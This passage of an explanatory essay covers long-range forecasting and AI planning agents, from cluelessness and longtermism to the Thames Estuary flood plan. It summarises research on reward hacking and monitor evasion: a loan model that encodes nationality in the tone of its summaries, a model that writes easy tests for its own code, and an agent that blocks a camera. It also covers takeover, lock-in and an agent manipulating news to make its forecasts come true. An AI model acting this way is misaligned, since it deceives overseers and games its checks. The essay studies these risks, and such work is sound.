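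The philosopher James Lenman objects that having no evidence either way doesn't justify giving two possibilities equal probability. A rule that always assigned equal probabilities in such cases would contradict itself. It would give a book of unknown colour a 50% chance of being red if the options were "red" and "not red", but a much lower chance if the options were ten different colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version of the rule must be right, because we rely on it when we give a coin we know nothing about a 50% chance of landing heads.

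Greaves is more worried by *complex* cluelessness, where there are good reasons to expect large indirect benefits, good reasons to expect large indirect harms, and no clear way to weigh them. A charity that distributes mosquito nets can estimate how many children's deaths it prevents. But preventing those deaths also affects population size, which could do more good or harm than the nets do directly. Outside funding for health services might also make people less likely to demand good services from their own government.

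Suppose the direct benefit of a donation is worth 10, and its indirect effect is either +50 or −50. If the indirect effect has a 70% chance of being good, the donation is worth 30. If the chance is 30%, the donation is worth −10. Someone who finds both probabilities reasonable doesn't know whether donating does good or harm. They also wouldn't be justified in settling on 50% just because the arguments are inconclusive, since the arguments on each side don't mirror each other.

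Greaves explores the idea that in such cases a rational person should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. On the version that seems most promising to Greaves, it can be indeterminate whether donating is the right thing to do. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves thinks.

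Complex cluelessness is a problem for ordinary planning too. Greaves points out that a government deciding whether to raise taxes for education, or a student choosing a degree, has strong reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people make such decisions without feeling paralysed, which may mean donors worry too much. Research can narrow some of the disagreements. Economists can study how child deaths affect birth rates, for example, although that wouldn't settle whether a larger population is good.

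### Effects that last until something cancels them

Longtermists think that what we should do depends mainly on how our actions affect the far future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Tarsney tests this view with a model in which an action improves the world, and the improvement lasts until a later event cancels it. For example, a reform stops making a difference once a later government reverses it, or once the same reform would have happened anyway.

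If cancelling events have a constant rate of *r* per year and the better state has a constant value per year, then

expected value = change in probability × value per year ÷ r

If a reform has a 2% chance of being cancelled each year, its effect lasts 50 years on average, and the chance that it still makes a difference after a century is about 14%. The cancellation rate, *r*, therefore works like a discount rate, and 1 ÷ *r* acts like the horizon in Jiang and colleagues' model. But here distant benefits count for less because they are less likely to exist, which is true even if the planner's model is perfect.

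Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. A public health programme provides about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research to prevent human extinction raises the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion, a deliberately low estimate. Tarsney counts only the benefits after those thousand years, which last until a later catastrophe destroys civilisation or until another civilisation would have appeared had ours not survived.

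If humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life every year, extinction research is better than the health programme only if *r* is below about 0.000000012 per year, or one cancelling event every 83 million years. If humanity settles other stars, the value at stake grows over time, and the threshold rises to 0.000135, or one event about every 7,400 years. The table shows the value of extinction research as a multiple of the health programme's.

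| One cancelling event every | If humanity stays on Earth | If humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

Nobody can measure *r*, and plausible values give answers ranging from "clearly worse" to "billions of times better". The answer also depends heavily on the other assumptions. For example, if $1 million improves the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion, and a future Earth produces 100 times as much value as today, the threshold for staying on Earth becomes one event in about 170 years.

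Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about these numbers. Suppose we think space settlement has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening and, if it does, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that cancelling events occur as rarely as once in a million years. Extinction research then has at least 47 times the expected value of the health programme. But nearly all of that value comes from scenarios with a combined chance of one in a million, and even in those scenarios the money would almost certainly make no difference. Tarsney thinks the case for longtermism survives if we maximise expected value, but admits that it may depend on taking minuscule probabilities very seriously, and philosophers disagree about whether we should.

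The model gives good reason to think that acting for the far future doesn't require detailed forecasts of it. Someone trying to prevent extinction needs to know only that extinction would be very hard to reverse and that survival might last, not who will govern in 2500 or what people will believe. Changes to institutions or values are usually easier to undo and more likely to happen later anyway, so Tarsney expects their effects to be cancelled sooner. Some institutions may last once established, but we don't know which ones.

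However, this doesn't remove the need for forecasts altogether. Anyone spending money to prevent extinction still has to judge which projects lower the risk, and that requires a conditional forecast. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, experts and superforecasters couldn't even agree on the size of the risks.

Tarsney considers the possibility that a civilisation survives but drifts between good and bad conditions, so that the expected value of keeping it going is close to zero. He doubts that good and bad would balance so exactly, but thinks the worry deserves more study.

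### Does better long-range planning give an advantage?

In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that superior intelligence brings less advantage the longer the plan. They were responding to the fear that an AI system with long-term goals could outplan humanity and take control.

The main argument is that a skilled forecaster's advantage over a simple rule shrinks with lead time and disappears at the forecast horizon, beyond which extra intelligence adds nothing. AI should therefore have its largest advantage in work that people can judge soon after it is finished, such as engineering, and a much smaller one in setting strategy for a company or country.

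Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. An adviser can explain a recommendation in terms of something measurable, such as selling at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy too complicated to explain, as a chess program does when it sacrifices a queen, and the firm would have to trust it for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would work outside games, because the real world is too unpredictable.

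They also think long-term planning is hard to learn by trial and error. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 1 attempt in 200 will get through 50 steps and give the system a successful example to learn from.

Barak and Edelman cite cognitive test scores from Swedish army entrance exams. The chief executives of large companies averaged 6.7, against 7.4 for doctors, but earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that companies would choose much higher scorers to lead them if processing information quickly were the key to long-term decisions. This is weak evidence about AI. The test may not measure what makes a good leader, and the range of ability among Swedish men is a poor guide to a system that goes far beyond it.

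The forecasting evidence gives their main argument mixed support. In Tetlock's 25-year study, expertise didn't help in forecasting border changes, which fits their argument, but it helped more in forecasting nuclear weapons at 10 and 25 years than at five. So on some subjects, expertise helps more at longer lead times, at least until the forecast horizon.

Even a small advantage can decide a contest. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy can choose when to attack, even if neither side can forecast next month. A commenter on the essay adds that an AI system needs only one long-range strategy that people can't match, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists.

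The distinction between short-term and long-term work is also less clear than the essay suggests. Another reader points out that scientists often follow long programmes. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture well before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later completed the proof. An AI system trained only on short tasks might still learn to plan over long periods. Barak and Edelman accept that this could happen, but expect preventing it to be easier than giving a long-term planner the right goals.

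The most serious objection is that long-range plans don't always depend on long-range forecasts. An agent that gathers money, computing power and allies will be better placed in almost any version of 2050, even if it can't predict which one will happen. Unpredictability limits elaborate strategies that depend on how rivals will respond at each step, but it protects much less against an agent that patiently accumulates resources.

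## What do these limits mean for AI agents that plan on society's behalf?

An AI agent that planned for a city or a country would decide what to build, how much to save and when to change the plan, and people would live with the results for decades. Governments mostly use AI for smaller tasks. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of 36 OECD countries use it in at least one area of government, most often in internal processes and public services. Only 28% of the countries systematically assess its effects, according to Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation*, so most would find it hard to tell whether AI had improved their decisions.

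Long-range planners use AI as an assistant. The OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight* draws on a survey of 167 of them in government, business, universities and civil society. Most used AI to look for early signs of change, analyse large datasets and help write scenarios. The World Economic Forum, which ran the survey with the OECD, says many worried about AI inventing facts and thought it relied too much on existing knowledge to reason well about the future. The survey can't show whether AI improved anyone's plans.

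Agents get much more freedom in simulations. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run an imaginary startup for a year, with a growing payroll and some clients who tried to cheat them. Only three models consistently finished with more than the $200,000 they started with, although the best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged $1.27 million. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) extended the test to 500 days. The strongest agents wrote programs to forecast customer losses and cash in different scenarios. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) put six agents in charge of the farms, roasters and shops in a small coffee economy for 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

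These simulations test whether an agent can make hundreds of decisions that fit together and recover from early mistakes, but they are a poor test of whether it can predict what will happen in a real year. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), for example, suppliers negotiate by fixed rules, and only the wording of their messages varies between runs. An agent can learn those rules, but a real supplier can go bankrupt in a way no programmer thought to include. *Business Arena* (2026) notes that simplifying a market makes agents easier to grade but removes much of what makes business hard.

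### Long tasks and long lead times

The best-known measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports for each model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how far ahead a model can forecast, though the name may suggest that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models reached up to 27 hours in November 2026.

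The 27-hour figure measures how long a task takes a person, not how far ahead a model can forecast. A demographer might need a week to project a country's pensions to 2070, while a pundit can name the winner of the next election in a second. The pension projection is the longer task, but it may well be the more accurate forecast.

METR estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, they would grow from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in a little under two years. By late 2028 the best models could complete about half of the tasks that would take one person a year, but the trend would not make party politics in 2040 any easier to forecast.

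The time horizon needs careful interpretation even as a measure of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that AI moved from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

Most of the tasks also have checkable answers, and METR's results were weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The article also explains that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, is harder to apply when success takes a long time to confirm. A plan for 2050 is an extreme case, because its result won't be known for 24 years, which is too late to train the model that made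 it.

### Choosing a plan without trusting one forecast

Planners had to cope with weak forecasts long before they had AI. In their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out a method now called robust decision making. Analysts list the possible plans and the things they can't predict, and a computer works out how each plan would do in thousands of possible futures, each with a different combination of those unknowns. The analysts then look for the futures in which a promising plan fails, revise the plan to cope with them, and test it again.

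One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in some future than the best plan for that future. Suppose a town is choosing between a low sea wall, a high one, and a low one with foundations wide enough to raise it later. The table gives the total cost of building and flood damage.

| Plan | Sea rises a little | Sea rises moderately | Sea rises a lot | Largest regret |
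|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 30 | 100 | 45 |
| High wall | 50 | 50 | 55 | 40 |
| Wall that can be raised | 15 | 35 | 65 | 10 |

The wall that can be raised isn't the cheapest in any of the three futures, but it costs at most 10 more than the cheapest. It has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of a large rise in sea level is between 12.5% and 60%, so experts could disagree widely about that chance and still recommend the same wall.

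Regret depends heavily on which futures the analysts include. Suppose they add a future with an enormous storm, in which the high wall costs 55 and the wall that can be raised costs 300. The largest regret of the raisable wall rises to 245, and the town would choose the high wall, even if such a storm had a one-in-a-million chance. So planners don't need precise probabilities, but they still have to decide which futures are too unlikely to include.

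An AI agent could help a great deal with the search by testing far more combinations than a human team could and proposing futures that the team had missed. But it can only test what its model of the world includes.

### The Thames Estuary plan

A related method, adaptive pathways, replaces one fixed plan with several possible sequences of action and rules for switching between them. *Thames Estuary 2100* (Environment Agency, 2021) describes such a plan for protecting London from tidal floods. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, and its partners first published the plan in 2012.

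The Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates across the river, now holds back storm tides. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) sets out the four main options the plan keeps open for the end of the century. London could improve the barrier, improve it and add places to store floodwater, build a new barrier, or build one with locks that could also close on ordinary high tides.

Nobody had to choose among these in 2012. The Environment Agency instead monitors the estuary, reviews the evidence every five years and updates the plan every ten. Its 2021 review looked at ten indicators, including sea level, river flows and the number of people and buildings at risk. The sea could rise by up to 1.15 metres by 2100 under the higher climate scenario, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021).

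The first full update, in 2023, changed several deadlines, which Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists.

| Step | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose what to do about the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

*Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) says the sea was rising at about the rate the original plan expected, so the 2070 date stayed. The Environment Agency moved the decision to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. It also found that the costs and benefits of the options had become much closer. A city that had committed in 2012 to one of the two favoured options would have given up alternatives that now look about as good.

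A pathway works only if the warning comes early enough to act on. For a barrier, a simple rule would be

level at which to decide = level at which the barrier fails − rate of rise × years needed to replace it

Suppose a barrier fails once the sea has risen 60 cm, the sea is rising 1 cm a year and a replacement takes 30 years. The city must decide on a replacement by the time the sea has risen 30 cm. If the rate increases to 1.5 cm a year, it must decide by 15 cm. A city that learns of the faster rate when the sea has risen 25 cm is almost seven years late.

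London may face a version of this problem. The Environment Agency published a summary of its 15-year review in August 2026. Later that month, RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that London will need a new barrier 20 years earlier because of climate change. If that means 2050, a decision in 2040 would leave ten years to plan and build it, compared with 30 years in the 2023 update.

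An AI agent could take over much of the routine work, such as reading the tide gauges, inspecting reports on the condition of the walls, and updating the projections and the value of each option whenever new data arrived. But it would need stricter standards of evidence than a review held every five years, because it would check more often. If each check has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, 20 reviews in a century will probably raise none, but monthly checks will raise about 12.

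Handing the final choice to an AI agent would be much harder. Someone has to decide how much flood risk is acceptable and whose riverside loses its view or its wildlife. The Environment Agency owns only 12% of the estuary's flood defences, so the plan also depends on persuading the owners of the other 88%.

Planners can wait for a signal before responding to changes in sea level, which are slow and which engineers can measure. Revolutions give too little warning for this method. Mass protests gave about a month's notice before the Berlin Wall opened, so a planner who needs ten years to respond has to prepare for several outcomes in advance.

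### Training an agent to rely on human foresight

Monitoring and review help only if people can tell when an agent's plan is going wrong. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) worry that future agents will learn strategies people can't understand well enough to check. They propose a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), that leaves the long-range judgement to people.

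In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that lead to the largest total of present and future rewards. MONA leaves out the future rewards and adds a score for how useful the action looks to an overseer:

ordinary training: maximise reward now + all later rewards

MONA: maximise reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer must score the agent's action without seeing how it turns out. Suppose a city rewards an agent for reducing reported flood damage. Under ordinary training, the agent might learn to change the reporting rules and then neglect the flood walls, because together these steps earn a high reward. Under MONA, better figures later don't increase the reward for the first step, so the agent will change the reporting rules only if the overseer thinks that is a good idea in itself.

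Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on small problems where they could see the cheating. In one, a language model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from the rewritten text. They constructed the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, which a monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't detect. A Welsh applicant got a more favourable summary than an English one with identical finances. Under MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decisions, and the model did about as well as it could without that information.

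In another experiment, a model wrote programs and some of the tests used to grade them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. When trained with MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

MONA's main drawback is that it rules out good plans that nobody understands, along with the bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think monitoring can still catch most cheating.

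MONA also doesn't stop an agent from cheating in a single step, for example by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. The MONA paper therefore advises making each step too small to do unacceptable damage. That is difficult in public works, where approving a dam is one step and its effects last a century.

For long-range planning, MONA can be only as good as the overseer's foresight. In Otis's study of seven trials, individual academics picked the better of two policies 65% of the time. If one of them at a time supplied the approval, they would reward the worse policy in about a third of cases. MONA would stop the agent from developing an elaborate scheme to exploit those mistakes, but the agent would still learn them.

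Farquhar and colleagues found that approval scores can be useful even when they are inaccurate. In a simple grid world, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and could cheat by blocking the camera pointed at the hole. When they added random errors to the approval scores, the agent had to plan more steps ahead by itself to do the task well, which made it more likely to discover the cheat. Even with large errors, there was a planning length at which the agent did the task well without cheating. But these errors were random, whereas overseers often make the same mistake as each other, as most forecasters did when they underestimated AI progress.

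Using actual outcomes to improve the approval can reward the agent for influencing those outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried something close to this in the loan task by scoring each summary on the decision that another, fixed model made from it. The hidden signals came back because the agent learned to influence that model. They suggest prediction markets or research teams as better-informed overseers, but market traders who spotted a hidden trick might bet that it would work, and the agent would earn approval for it.

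### What the developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current stage of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. The company also urges extreme caution about granting AI any high-stakes power that people could not later take back.

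OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the revised spec as saying that models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, be truthful about their uncertainty, and strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

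An agent planning a dam can foresee its effect on floods downstream, but not its effect on who governs the region in 40 years. If the agent counted only the foreseeable effects, it would treat the rest as zero and might sound far too sure that the dam was worth building. The duty to be truthful about uncertainty should prevent that, if the agent knows how poor long-range forecasts are.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in the spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. An AI agent planning for the public would meet hard cases all the time, such as a flood wall that protects one town by sending more water to the next.

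Both documents describe what a company wants, but training can produce something else. The loan model had a clear instruction to ignore nationality, and ordinary training taught it to get around that instruction.

### Short mandates or long commitments?

One response to weak foresight is to give planning agents mandates of only a few years, limit them to steps that people can reverse, and have humans review their work often. An agent that has to justify itself every few years can't pursue a mistaken forecast for long. Past forecasts support this approach, since experts have been overconfident for as long as people have scored their predictions, and Charlesworth and colleagues' projections of falling prejudice went wrong within four years.

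The opposing view is that waiting also has lasting effects. A city that puts off a sea wall for 20 years allows 20 more years of building on the flood plain. Some risks need commitments that last longer than any one government. A trial can also cost more than it is worth, as with the tram line in the last section.

Reviews can also undermine the commitments they are meant to supervise. Suppose a company will build a flood gate only if the city pays for it over 30 years. If each five-yearly review has a 10% chance of cancelling the payments, they have a 59% chance of surviving all five reviews before the 30 years end. The company will charge more to cover that risk, or refuse to build.

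Separating how far ahead an agent looks from how long it has authority resolves part of this dispute. The Thames plan covers the period to 2100 and beyond, but people review it every five years. An agent could likewise have a five-year mandate and still be required to consider effects in 2100.

The remaining disagreement is about projects that can't be built in stages. For these projects, the subject matters more than any general rule. A long commitment is much easier to defend when it depends on slow-moving variables, such as the number of pensioners in 2050, than when it depends on what voters will think by then. A government could therefore let an agent commit money to pensions for decades but give it no such power over schools or the press, where people's future values are the main thing at stake.

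A short mandate may still be hard to end, though. Suppose a city lets an agent run its water supply for five years, then renews the arrangement three times. After 20 years, most of the engineers who knew how to run it have retired, and the city can't realistically take the job back. In the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of whole societies this way, without any AI system seizing power. Institutions respond to people partly because they need people's work and cooperation, and that need shrinks as AI takes over the work. To be able to end the mandate on time, the city would have to keep paying engineers to practise running the system.

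### Planners that control what they predict

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could let an institution pursue the same goals for an extremely long time. Governments change partly because leaders die, officials disobey and successors reinterpret what the founders wanted. A government run by AI could store exact copies of the systems that interpret its goals, check every later system against them, and rely on AI police and soldiers that never change sides. This depends on developers being able to give AI systems goals that stay fixed, which nobody can yet guarantee. The government would also have to survive foreign rivals and natural disasters.

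A government that controlled what people did and learned would find its society much easier to forecast. In Granovetter's riot example, whether the crowd riots depends on whether one person breaks the first window, so police could make the crowd predictable by arresting that person beforehand. Generational replacement would also become predictable if the government decided what every child learned.

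A planning agent can improve its forecasts by gaining power, which goes further than influencing people by publishing the forecasts. Suppose 100 towns will vote on a new road, and each is equally likely to accept or reject it. The best possible forecaster gives every town a 50% chance of accepting and gets a Brier score of 0.25. If an agent controls enough of the local news to make each town 95% likely to accept, it can forecast 95% and expect a score of 0.0475. Its error falls by 81% even though it understands the towns no better.

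Some planners make life predictable in ways people welcome. A state pension makes incomes in old age easier to forecast, and a good water company makes it almost certain that the taps will work tomorrow. Predictability becomes dangerous when people have lost the power to change what they dislike, but in these cases voters can still change the pension or replace the company's managers.

A city could judge how well an agent forecasts by testing it on outcomes it can't influence, such as rainfall or votes in towns where it has no role. At each review, the city could also ask outside engineers how long replacing the agent would take and how much it would cost. If both estimates rise at every review, the city is losing control, however accurate the agent's forecasts have become.
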